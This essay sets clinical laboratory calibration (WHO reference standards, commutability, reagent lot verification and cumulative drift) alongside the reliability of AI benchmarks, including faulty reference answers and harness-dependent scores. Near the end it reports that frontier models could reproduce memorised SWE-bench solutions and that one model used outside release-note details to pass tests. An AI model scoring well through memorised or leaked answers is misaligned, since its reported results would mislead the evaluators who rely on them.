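Any error in the old value passes in full to the new one. If the old value of 1.11 was 2% too high, the new value of 1.08 is also 2% too high, and so is the ISI of every reagent that manufacturers calibrate against it. The published 95% confidence interval, 1.05 to 1.11, does not include this error because it reflects only the scatter among the eight operators.

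The interval is probably too narrow even for that, because the study has closer to four independent results than eight. The two operators in each laboratory tested the same plasma samples, and in three of the four laboratories their results agreed to within 0.01. Averaging within each laboratory first gives an interval of about 1.03 to 1.13. For the patient above, the INR could then be anywhere from about 2.8 to 3.0. That uncertainty would rarely change a dose, but it comes from a single replacement.

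After $n$ replacements, the current value is the original value multiplied by $n$ slopes. If each slope has an independent relative uncertainty of $u$, the total relative uncertainty is about $u\sqrt{n}$. The study's standard error was about 1%, so five replacements with the same error would give a total of about 2.2%. If a flaw in the procedure pushed all five errors in the same direction, they would add up to about 5%.

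WHO kept two thromboplastin standards, one human and one rabbit. It calibrated each replacement against both and assigned it the average of the resulting values. Van der Helm and colleagues report that the uncertainty grew with each replacement and that this averaging may have biased the International Sensitivity Index (ISI). Their scheme has only one primary standard, used with a prescribed manual technique. A commercial instrument would be easier to use, but the ISI depends on how the laboratory measures clotting time, and such instruments generally leave the market within 20 years.

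An independent reference can help reveal accumulated error. Factor VIII is the clotting protein that people with haemophilia A lack, and one unit of it should equal the activity in one millilitre of normal plasma. When WHO needed to replace the first standard, from 1971, 15 laboratories compared the candidate with it and with fresh plasma from many healthy people. According to *An International Collaborative Study of Factor VIII*, an ampoule of the candidate contained 1.14 units when measured against the old standard, but only as much activity as 1.05 millilitres of average normal plasma, a 9% difference. The old standard may have lost activity in storage, which would make a new one look stronger, or the donors' plasma may have differed from the plasma used to define the original unit. The committee had to choose between staying consistent with the old standard and returning to the original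 meaning of the unit.

### Linking two scales that both stay in use

People sometimes want to keep an old measurement scale after a better one is developed. One example is the scale for HbA1c, which is haemoglobin with glucose attached. Its share of all haemoglobin reflects a person's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. In the United States, the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) links laboratories' results to the procedure used in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, so doctors can relate a result such as 7% to a patient's risk of complications. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) later developed a more accurate reference system. It is calibrated with mixtures of purified HbA1c and another form of haemoglobin, HbA0, and reports results in millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin.

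The two networks measured the same samples and fitted a line, the *master equation*. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives it as

$$\text{NGSP (\%)} = 0.09148 \times \text{IFCC (mmol/mol)} + 2.152$$

and laboratories commonly round the coefficients to 0.0915 and 2.15. An IFCC result of 53 mmol/mol becomes 4.85 + 2.15 = 7.0%.

This changes the values as well as the unit. As a plain percentage, 53 mmol/mol is 5.3%, so the NGSP figure for the same blood is 1.7 points higher, presumably because the trial's procedure also counted some molecules that were not HbA1c. The equation gives a gap of 1.9 points at 30 mmol/mol and 1.5 at 75. A doctor who treated the two percentages as interchangeable could mistake poorly controlled diabetes for good control.

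The conversion is valid only if the two procedures are related in the same way in the samples being converted as in the samples used to derive the equation. Some people carry an unusual form of haemoglobin that affects one procedure more than the other, so an equation that is right for the average patient can be wrong for them. The equation also holds only over the range of the original data. At 0 mmol/mol, for example, it gives a meaningless HbA1c of 2.15%.

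For the equation to stay accurate, both scales must also remain stable. If the NGSP laboratories' results drifted upwards by 0.1 points, the equation would be off by that amount. In a talk on the programme, Little (2022) says that NGSP monitors its network monthly and compares it with the IFCC network twice a year. *The IFCC reference measurement system for HbA1c* describes 12 rounds of comparison, which included blood samples of unknown value. Laboratories measured these samples by the IFCC procedure and by the American, Japanese and Swedish procedures, partly to check whether the equations relating the procedures were stable.

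Even a valid equation adds uncertainty. An uncertainty of 1 mmol/mol in the IFCC result becomes 0.09 points on the NGSP scale, and the uncertainty of the fitted line is added to that.

Traceability also depends on the type of sample. NGSP (2020) limits its traceability claim to fresh blood and advises caution with processed material, such as freeze-dried samples. EurA1c (2021), a European survey of HbA1c laboratories, keeps its results for fresh and freeze-dried samples in separate databases.

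### Commutability

A processed sample can mislead even if its certified value is correct. Suppose a laboratory certifies that a freeze-dried serum contains 100 units of some protein. A hospital test detects the protein with an antibody, but freeze-drying has changed the protein's shape, so the antibody binds only 80% of it. In fresh patient samples, the antibody binds all of it. The test therefore reads 80 on the reference serum but correctly reads 100 on a patient sample that contains 100 units.

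The manufacturer sees the 80, concludes that the test reads too low, and multiplies all its results by 1.25. The reference serum now reads 100, matching its certificate, but the patient's sample reads 125. Calibration has introduced an error that measuring the reference serum again will never reveal.

More generally, let the test's signal be $k_r$ per unit in the reference material and $k_p$ per unit in patient samples. Calibrating with the reference material means dividing every signal by $k_r$. For a patient with concentration $c$, the result is

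$$\frac{k_p \, c}{k_r}$$

which is correct only if $k_p = k_r$. In the example the ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

A material without this problem is *commutable*. IUPAC's definition of *commutability of a reference material* requires the relation between two procedures' results to be closely the same for the material as for routine samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that commutability depends on the particular pair of procedures as well as the material. For example, another manufacturer's antibody might bind to a part of the protein that freeze-drying does not alter, in which case the same serum would calibrate that test correctly.

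To test for commutability, a laboratory measures a few dozen fresh patient samples by both procedures and plots the results against each other. It fits a line and draws a band around it that should contain 95% of further patient samples. Then it measures the reference material by both procedures. Van der Helm and colleagues applied this test to freeze-dried control plasmas and classed a material as not commutable if its average result fell outside the band. In the example above, the patient samples would lie along a line of equal readings, while the reference serum would read 100 by the reference procedure and 80 by the hospital test.

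This method makes it easier for a material to pass when the test is poor, because the band widens as the patient results scatter more. Researchers can instead set in advance how much the material's bias may differ from that of patient samples. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* used fixed bias limits for a WHO material for the soluble transferrin receptor, a protein that laboratories measure to detect iron deficiency. The material met the limits for all six procedures in the study. After the manufacturers recalibrated with it, the variation between procedures' results for the same patient sample fell from 1.6–8.1 milligrams per litre to 0.5–2.0.

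Materials can also be far from commutable. *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* examined samples for tests of troponin I, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Frozen pools of leftover patient serum were commutable for every test, but the processed materials that a quality-assessment programme had sent to laboratories were commutable for none, with biases from −83% to +944%. With the largest bias, the programme would have marked a laboratory as wrong by a factor of ten when its patient results might have been fine. A diluted certified reference material was commutable for only two of six pairs of tests.

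WHO standards can also have commutability problems. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* found that the standard for this virus behaved differently in whole blood, and that a commercial material grown in tissue culture, like the standard, showed a similar effect. The paper also notes that laboratories do not routinely assess commutability, partly because a study across many sites is hard to organise.

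If a manufacturer knows the ratio $k_p/k_r$, it can correct for it and still use the material. The correction is valid only while both numbers stay the same. A new batch of the reference material can change $k_r$, and *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) covers the checks for that case. A new lot of reagent, with slightly different antibodies, can change $k_r$ and $k_p$ by different amounts, so results for a control material may shift while patients' results stay the same, or the reverse.

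## How clinical laboratories check a new reagent lot

A reagent is a substance that reacts with a patient's sample to produce the signal an instrument measures. Manufacturers make reagents in batches, called lots, and when a hospital laboratory uses up one lot, it has to start another. Changing lots may change a patient's results, even though the instrument and written method stay the same. Laboratories therefore use patient samples to check that the new lot gives results acceptably close to the old lot's, a process called *lot verification*. They have to do this often and with limited resources, as would an evaluator who keeps replacing graders.

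### Why a new lot can change results

Many hospital tests use antibodies that bind to the substance being measured. Manufacturers extract some of these antibodies from animal blood and purify others from cell cultures, then add ingredients that keep the mixture stable and soluble. A supplier, or the supplier's own supplier, may change one ingredient without realising that it matters. According to MLO's *QC practices that prevent inaccurate results from reagent lot variances*, even a slight difference can affect how the signal relates to the concentration.

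Recalibrating the instrument with the new lot corrects only part of the difference between lots. If the new antibodies bind 5% more strongly to the hormone in both the calibrators and the patients' blood, recalibration removes the difference. If they bind 5% more strongly only in the patients' blood, the calibrators show no change and every patient's result rises by 5%.

A lot can also deteriorate in transport or storage, or the laboratory can calibrate it wrongly. Manufacturers test lots before release, but Alicia Algeciras-Schimnich of the Mayo Clinic points out in *Tackling Reagent Lot-to-Lot Verification in the Clinical Laboratory* that they may have few patient samples to test them on. Some problems therefore appear only after a laboratory has tested enough patients.

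Differences between reagent lots are often a few per cent. *Automated Competitive Protein‐Binding Assay for Total 25‐OH Vitamin D* compared three lots of a vitamin D test at three sites and found average differences of 3% and 4%. Individual samples varied much more. In the first comparison, about 95% of the individual differences lay between −22% and +16%, although part of that spread is ordinary measurement scatter.

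### Why control samples can mislead

Laboratories regularly measure *control materials*, which are samples manufactured to stay stable for months. A reading far from the expected value is a sign that something is wrong. Control materials are processed and may not be commutable, so they can respond to a new reagent lot differently from patients' blood. Matching control readings on the old and new lots therefore don't guarantee that patient results will match.

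Miller, Erek and colleagues (2011), in *Commutability limitations influence quality control results with different reagent lots*, measured how often this happens. They collected laboratories' records of 661 lot changes, covering 82 substances and seven types of instrument. Many laboratories ran more than one control material at a change, so the researchers had 1,483 cases in which to compare the shift in a control with the shift in patient samples.

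The control and patient shifts differed significantly in 40.9% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the threshold used. Most controls had shifted by less than one standard deviation, which a laboratory would normally find reassuring, yet 37.7% of these cases still showed a significant difference. Among controls that had shifted further, the figure was 57.0%. These percentages show that a control's reading is poor evidence of how patients' results have changed. They do not show how often a doctor would have been misled, because a significant difference can be too small to affect a patient.

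The problem may be less common elsewhere. *Analysis of short-term variation and long-term drift during reagent kit lot change* (Ambade, Misra and colleagues, 2021) found a significant difference between patient and control results in 16.7% of 60 lot changes at one Indian laboratory.

*Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift* describes a real change that the controls missed. In November 2017, staff at a Chinese laboratory noticed that several patients' results for creatinine, a waste product used to assess the kidneys, did not fit their symptoms or their earlier results. The controls had passed that day. The staff found that someone had accidentally started a new lot without verifying it. The test uses two reagents, so they combined the old lot's Reagent 1 with the new lot's Reagent 2. The results hardly differed from those of the old lot, which left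 the new Reagent 1 as the cause.

Controls can also give a false alarm. *A modified quality control protocol for infectious disease serology* examined 88 lot changes in tests for infections and found that 57 moved the control results by more than one standard deviation, with the largest shift at 7.71. A laboratory that kept its old control limits after such a shift would reject good runs. Controls supplied with the reagents can instead miss a real change. According to *Research and discussion on the evaluation scheme of reagent lot‐to‐lot differences*, the manufacturer may have "optimized" them to read correctly with each new lot, in which case they will show no change even if patients' results shift.

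### The EP26 procedure

Algeciras-Schimnich reports that laboratories used to have no agreed criteria for accepting a new lot, and that some tested three or four samples while others tested up to 40. In 2013 the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes guidelines for medical laboratories, issued a common procedure called EP26. Its second edition, *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change* (Johansen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022), separates the decisions a laboratory makes once for each test from the short check it repeats for every lot.

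The laboratory first decides how large a change between lots would be clinically unacceptable. This limit, called the critical difference $C$, depends on how doctors use the test, so no formula can determine it. One of the guideline's examples uses a thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) concentration of 5.4 milli-international units per litre (mIU/L), near a level at which doctors make decisions. TSH rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. If the laboratory decides that a 10% change at this concentration would be too much, $C$ is 0.54 mIU/L.

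**Random error.** The laboratory also needs two measures of random error. *Repeatability*, $s_r$, is the standard deviation of the results when the laboratory measures the same sample several times in a row. *Within-lot imprecision*, $s_L$, is the standard deviation over a longer period with one lot, so it also includes day-to-day variation. In the guideline's data for TSH at 5.4 mIU/L, $s_r$ is 0.16 and $s_L$ is 0.20.

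**The number of samples and the rejection limit.** If the laboratory tests $N$ samples with each lot, the average difference between the lots has a random error of its own. The guideline gives the resulting numbers in tables, and the entries in its worked illustration agree with

$$s_D = \sqrt{2\left[(s_L^2 - s_r^2) + \frac{s_r^2}{N}\right]}$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the average difference. The 2 is there because both lots contribute error. Only the last term shrinks with more samples. The first term is the day's own error, which affects all the samples in a run in the same way.

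The laboratory then chooses a rejection limit $R$ below the critical difference. If it used the critical difference itself as the limit, a lot that was exactly 10% too high would pass half the time, whenever random error happened to bring the measured difference below 10%. The chance of catching such a lot is the *power* of the check:

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{C - R}{s_D}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Laboratories typically want a power of 80% or 90%.

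For the TSH test, eight samples give an $s_D$ of 0.188 mIU/L. With the limit at 0.55 of the critical difference, or about 0.30 mIU/L, the power is 90%. With a looser limit of 0.60, the power would not quite reach 90% with any number of samples, because of the error they all share.

That shared error can make a check impractical. For a test whose critical difference is only 1.5 times its within-lot imprecision, the guideline's table lists 10 samples if repeatability accounts for all of that imprecision. If repeatability is 95% of it, the table lists 114 samples, with slightly less power. A laboratory in that position could run the comparison over several days, since the shared error differs from day to day, or accept lower power.

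A tight limit also rejects some good lots. In the TSH example, a new lot identical to the old one would fail about 11% of the time. A more precise test rejects fewer good lots. If the critical difference is three times the within-lot imprecision and all the scatter is repeatability, the guideline requires only three samples for a power of 92.9%, and by the same formula about 3% of identical lots would fail.

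**The comparison.** When a new lot arrives, the laboratory measures the chosen patient samples with both lots. Invented results for the TSH test might look like this, in mIU/L:

| Sample | Current lot | New lot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02 | 5.47 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 5.18 | 5.12 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 5.27 | 5.65 | +0.38 |
| 4 | 5.36 | 5.38 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 5.44 | 5.95 | +0.51 |
| 6 | 5.53 | 5.64 | +0.11 |
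| 7 | 5.61 | 5.96 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 5.79 | 5.79 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 5.40 | 5.62 | +0.22 |

Four of the eight samples differ by more than 0.30 mIU/L, but the limit applies to the average. The average difference is 0.22 mIU/L, or about 4%, which is below the limit, so the laboratory accepts the lot. Using the average keeps one bad reading from determining whether the lot is accepted. It could also hide a problem that affects only some patients, if a few large errors in one direction are offset by errors in the other.

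CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide* sets out the remaining steps in a flow chart. After accepting the lot, the laboratory runs its control materials. If the control results have shifted, the laboratory changes the controls' target values, because the patient samples have already shown that the lot is acceptable.

If the average difference reaches the limit, the laboratory investigates. The cause may be a fault in the new lot, or small calibration errors in opposite directions in the two lots. The instrument may also have drifted since the last control run, so MLO recommends testing the controls again immediately before the change. The laboratory can repeat the comparison with more samples, as long as it does not loosen the limit to fit the result. If the difference is real, the laboratory can reject the lot and ask the manufacturer for another,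 but a hospital can't always wait for one.

EP26 does not cover every test. Johansen and colleagues exclude tests that give only a category, such as positive or negative, unless the instrument gets that category by applying a cutoff to a continuous measurement. They also exclude clotting tests such as prothrombin time, where the conversion to INR already accounts for differences between reagents.

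### The insulin-like growth factor 1 case

Even a check on patient samples can miss a shift. Doctors measure the hormone insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1) when they suspect that a patient's body produces too much growth hormone. Algeciras-Schimnich and her colleagues at the Mayo Clinic began to see high IGF-1 results in patients whose "clinical picture was not consistent with growth hormone excess," as she told the laboratory magazine CLN. They eventually traced the problem to inconsistent reagent lots.

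The University of Virginia Medical Center had similar trouble with the same test. Both hospitals compared old and new lots in the usual way, on a few patient samples. According to Westgard QC's *Could your laboratory catch this error?*, these comparisons did not detect the growing error. The error seems to have lasted several years. The Mayo Clinic estimated that a laboratory testing 1,000 patients a month might produce 50 false positives a month, or 600 a year, each of which could lead to more tests and considerable worry.

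Algeciras-Schimnich and her colleagues published their analysis in 2013, the year the first edition of EP26 appeared, so the case is evidence against the informal checks of the time. A statistically planned check also tends to miss small shifts. In the TSH example, a lot with a true shift of 4% above its predecessor has only about a one-in-three chance of failing. The laboratory designed the check to catch a change of 10%, and it has no reason to reject a lot for 4%. But if the next lot also reads 4% higher than the one before it, results will be about 8% above those from the original lot.

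### When every change passes but the sum does not

Thompson and Chesher (2018), in *Lot-to-Lot Variation*, point out that the usual protocols, including CLSI's, can miss shifts that build up over several lots. Each comparison treats the current lot as correct, even if that lot itself read a little higher than the one before. Suppose three new lots in a row each read 4% higher than the last, and a patient whose TSH never changes has a first result of 4.80 mIU/L.

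| Lot | Change from previous lot | Decision | Total change from first lot | Patient's result (mIU/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | – | – | 4.80 |
| Second | +4% | Accept | +4.0% | 4.99 |
| Third | +4% | Accept | +8.2% | 5.19 |
| Fourth | +4% | Accept | +12.5% | 5.40 |

Three successive increases of 4% compound to $1.04^3 = 1.125$, so the fourth lot gives results 12.5% higher than the first. The laboratory had decided that 10% was too much, but each comparison between consecutive lots showed a change of no more than 4%. The patient now appears to have reached the concentration at which doctors make decisions.

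With the limits above, a single jump of 10% would pass about one time in ten, while three successive true rises of 4% would all pass about three times in ten. A gradual change is therefore more likely to pass than a sudden one, even though the total change is larger. The guideline notes this weakness and includes a section on the problems of using lot comparisons to monitor long-term trends.

Whether lot changes add up like this depends on how the manufacturer sets each lot's value. If it adjusts every lot to the same stable reference with an independent error of 3%, any two lots typically differ by about 4%, however many came between them, and a high lot tends to be followed by a lower one. If it matches each lot only to the one before, the errors accumulate, as they do when WHO replaces a biological standard.

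The evidence for drift in real tests is mixed. The article *Calibration* cites a Norwegian study in which blood glucose results rose over more than seven years, both in people with diabetes and in people presumed healthy. The cause was a series of lot changes that the manufacturer had not corrected. Ambade and colleagues found no drift in the three substances they checked, but their data covered only one year, a short time in which to detect a slow change.

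### Partial remedies

A laboratory can detect drift by tracking a *moving average* of results from, say, the most recent 1,000 patients, updated as new results arrive. Patients differ too much for one person's result to reveal much about the test, but the average over many patients should stay fairly constant. If results have a standard deviation equal to 40% of their mean, the average of 1,000 has a random error of about 1.3%. A shift of 4% would then stand out against a well-established baseline, and one of 12.5% would be obvious.

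This method needs no stored material, and it avoids commutability problems because it uses real patient samples. It also continues across lot changes, whereas a laboratory that resets its control targets with every new lot breaks up the record that might have shown a trend. In the IGF-1 case, doctors noticed the excess of high results one patient at a time, and a moving average might have shown it earlier.

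But the average can also change because the patients do. If the hospital opens a thyroid clinic, its average TSH will probably rise with no fault in the reagent, and levels of some substances vary with the seasons. The warning also comes late. A laboratory that tests 50 patients a day needs 20 working days to collect 1,000 results, and by then it has reported all of them. If the new lot is wrong, the laboratory faces the same look-back as the refrigerator inspector with a faulty thermometer. Moving averages also work poorly for rare tests, which may take a year or more to produce enough results.

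Laboratories can also share data, another partial remedy that Thompson and Chesher discuss. In a Norwegian programme that MLO describes, 27 laboratories pooled their patient-sample comparisons for a year, covering 28 or 29 lot changes in five tests. The average differences between lots ranged from 2.2% for HbA1c to 5.5% for D-dimer, which doctors measure when they suspect a blood clot.

Pooling helps because it averages out the error that all the samples in one run share. If ten laboratories each ran the TSH comparison on the same pair of lots, the random error of the combined result would fall from 0.188 to about 0.06 mIU/L. A 4% difference, or 0.22 mIU/L, would then be more than three times that error, so the laboratories could measure it reliably and keep a running total over successive lots. They would still have to decide in advance what total to accept. Pooling also requires several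 laboratories to receive the same lot at about the same time, and an early user may have reported many results before the others have tested it.

The most direct remedy is to compare each new lot with results from a lot older than the current one. A laboratory could freeze portions of patient samples that it measured with the first lot and test some of them whenever the lot changes. In the TSH example, samples that originally averaged 5.40 mIU/L would average 6.07 on the fourth lot. The difference of 0.67 exceeds the critical difference of 0.54, although the fourth lot differs from the third by only 4%. According to MLO, a 2022 European guideline takes a related approach, in which the laboratory estimates the variation among lots from the test's whole quality-control history and can then see whether a new lot is unusual compared with all earlier ones.

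*Automated Competitive Protein‐Binding Assay for Total 25‐OH Vitamin D* gives an idea of how well stored samples work. A laboratory in Amersfoort, the Netherlands, followed two pools of patient serum over 13 months and four reagent lots. Results varied by 4.6% for the medium-concentration pool and 12.5% for the low-concentration pool, so a 4% shift would be hard to see in the low pool without many repeat measurements.

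Stored samples also run out, and they can change. If 4% of the hormone in the frozen samples breaks down while the new lot reads 4% too high, the two errors cancel and the laboratory sees no difference. It can guard against this by periodically measuring the samples with an independent reference procedure, but many hormones have none. The laboratory then has to judge whether the reagent or the samples have drifted.

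## What an AI evaluation result could be traced to

A laboratory that doubts a new lot of glucose reagent can trace its calibration back to a weighed amount of pure glucose. An evaluator who doubts a new grader also needs a reference to go back to. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word "benchmark" to surveyors, who cut a mark into a fixed surface and measured heights from it. An AI benchmark relies on "ground truth", the reference answers against which evaluators score a system, and Eriksson and colleagues point out that people are always involved in producing it. The final reference for AI results will therefore depend on human decisions, some of which are easier to keep fixed than others.

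### Four candidates for the top of the chain

An evaluation result could be traced to a set of items whose outcome a program can check. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the system under test submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so writing and vetting one is expensive. Scoring costs almost nothing, needs no grader, and should give the same result in ten years.

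Epoch AI also runs a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can only check a proof against the formal statement it is given, so a valid proof of a wrongly translated problem would still pass. AI wrote the formal versions of 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch warns that these may contain errors.

Mechanical checks suit only some safety questions. A program can test whether an attack on a practice computer worked, but not whether a reply to someone asking about painkillers was harmful.

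An evaluation result could be traced to labels from experts, who judge each answer separately and then settle their differences. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotators, who label a dataset before the system is tested, from evaluators, who judge the system's new outputs. A grader is an evaluator in this sense, while experts who label a stored set of answers once, for graders to score later, are closer to annotators. Their labels stay fixed and can follow the developer's policy closely, but each one takes experts' time.

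A cheaper reference is the average or majority opinion of a panel of ordinary raters, without trying to settle who is right. WS353, the set of word pairs that Welty and colleagues examined, used this kind of reference. If the evaluator wants to know whether users find a chatbot rude, the panel's opinion may be the right measurand. But that opinion changes with the panel and over time, as the new ratings for "Arafat" and "peace" showed.

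The last candidate is a fixed published procedure, which makes the result a method-defined quantity like Rockwell hardness. For the Erdős problems, Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Anyone can easily copy such a rule, as long as everything the procedure names remains available. If it names a commercial grader model and the company withdraws that model, nobody can carry out the procedure.

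| Reference | Stability | Cost | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanically checkable items | High, until systems learn the answers | High to write, low to score | Success at tasks a program can check |
| Expert-adjudicated labels | High for stored answers, until the policy changes | High per label | What the policy forbids, as experts read it |
| Agreement of a rater panel | Shifts with the panel and the period | Moderate | What a particular group of people thought |
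| Fixed published procedure | High while its parts remain available | Low to publish | What that procedure yields |

An evaluator can trace a result to both expert labels and a published procedure. In a chatbot safety test, the labels would define what counts as harmful, and the procedure would specify how the evaluator obtains the chatbot's answers.

### How precise human labels can be

Suppose that experts label stored answers as harmful or harmless, and that each expert gets one clear case in ten wrong through haste or oversight. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong with probability

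$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or a little under 1%. A larger panel would do better still.

But some cases are unclear because the rubric, the written instructions for labelling, is vague. Suppose the policy forbids "detailed" instructions for making a weapon, and an answer lists the ingredients without the amounts. If half of all competent experts would call that detailed, one panel of five may vote three to two for harmful and the next three to two against. Expanding the panel to five hundred would not resolve the disagreement, because about half the members would still vote each way.

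If 4% of the answers are like this, the share of harmful answers can move by up to 4 percentage points depending on how strictly one reads a single word. Metrologists call this *definitional uncertainty*, because it comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand. It is the minimum uncertainty of the result, however many answers are labelled. If every value in the 4-point range is equally plausible, the standard uncertainty is $4/\sqrt{12}$, or about 1.2 points, which is close to Anthropic's total failure rate for Claude Opus 4.1 (1.24%). The developer can reduce this uncertainty by writing a more precise policy, but that changes the measurand, and experts then have to review the old labels.

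OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives figures from a real labelling exercise. The company audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model changes software and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI wanted to know how many of the 731 public tasks were broken, for example because the tests reject correct solutions. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five experienced engineers, trained on the categories of fault, reviewed each task.

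The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. When the agents assigned a task a fault category, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and can let an incomplete solution pass. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents applied it to 4.1%.

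Two careful reviews of the same tasks therefore differed by 6.7 points. If the true figure could lie anywhere between them, the standard uncertainty is about 1.9 points, and reviewing more tasks in the same two ways wouldn't reduce it. That estimate may well be too small, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming their own views, which would tend to bring the two counts together. OpenAI reports a rounded figure of about 30%.

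This exercise provides no comparable figures for harmfulness labels. Agreement about harm is unlikely to be better than agreement about whether a test rejects a working program, because engineers can run the code, an advantage that raters of harmful answers lack.

Experts can have the same trouble even in mathematics, where the idea of a correct proof is unusually strict. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a panel that met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. The panel counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is the standard that journals apply when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

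### When the reference itself is wrong

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. People then checked the flags. In the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That left 338 problems in the benchmark.

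Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and code could check the answers. The code was reliable, but it compared some answers with a faulty reference. If every error had caused a correct answer to fail, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have changed whether an answer passed.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the new version and that their ranking is similar. An error that affects all models in roughly the same way would produce this pattern, much like a constant offset in a balance. The old version was probably adequate for choosing the better of two models, but anyone who used it to set a threshold, such as extra safeguards for any model above 50%, may have let through models that should have triggered it.

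If an evaluator compared an old score on the first version with a new score on the second, part of the apparent progress would come from corrections to the test. To put old results on the new scale, the evaluator could re-score saved answers where only the reference answer had changed. If the wording of a problem had changed, the model would have to attempt it again, which is possible only while the model is still available.

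SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, had more human checking. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit, in which at least six engineers examined each audited problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

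That percentage applies to 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are hard to solve, so they are over-represented in this sample. The audit found about 82 of them, which means that at least about 16.4% of the full 500 are faulty. The selection also favours problems whose tests reject good code, since these make a model fail, and mostly misses problems whose tests accept bad code.

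In one faulty problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A programmer could fix the bug correctly but fail the tests by giving the function another name. More than half of the faulty problems had tests that similarly required a particular way of writing the solution. Most of the others had tests for features that weren't in the description.

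If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included information from release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not specify. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, so their training data probably included this material.

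Memorised problems resemble the reference serum whose protein changed shape in the freeze-drier. A model that has seen the solutions does better on them than on new problems of the same difficulty, so its score no longer shows how well it would do the work the benchmark is meant to represent, even though the text of the problems hasn't changed. Keeping problems private delays this, but somebody must still hold them. Epoch discloses that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has exclusive access to part of it.

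OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

### One model, two harnesses, two scores

Even when the reference answers are correct, a result can depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize organisation. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same day.

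| Harness | What the model keeps between requests | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning state, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both runs used the benchmark's semi-private set of games. The 37-point gap between them comes from what the model could remember. In the Standard harness it keeps only what it writes down, while the Provider Adapter lets it continue from its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its result in the Standard harness at maximum effort. In this case the harness affected the score far more than the reasoning effort setting did.

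OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its scores. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

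Astra's two scores differ without either being an error, as hardness numbers from different procedures can. Carro and colleagues count the access method, settings, tools and budget as part of the subject under evaluation. On that view, ARC Prize evaluated two subjects, Astra with notes and Astra with a working memory, and the measurand is undefined when a result is reported with only the model's name.

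Press reports showed how easily results from different harnesses get mixed up. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW had also published the comparison, without noting that the harnesses differed. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces its lead from about 92 points to 55.

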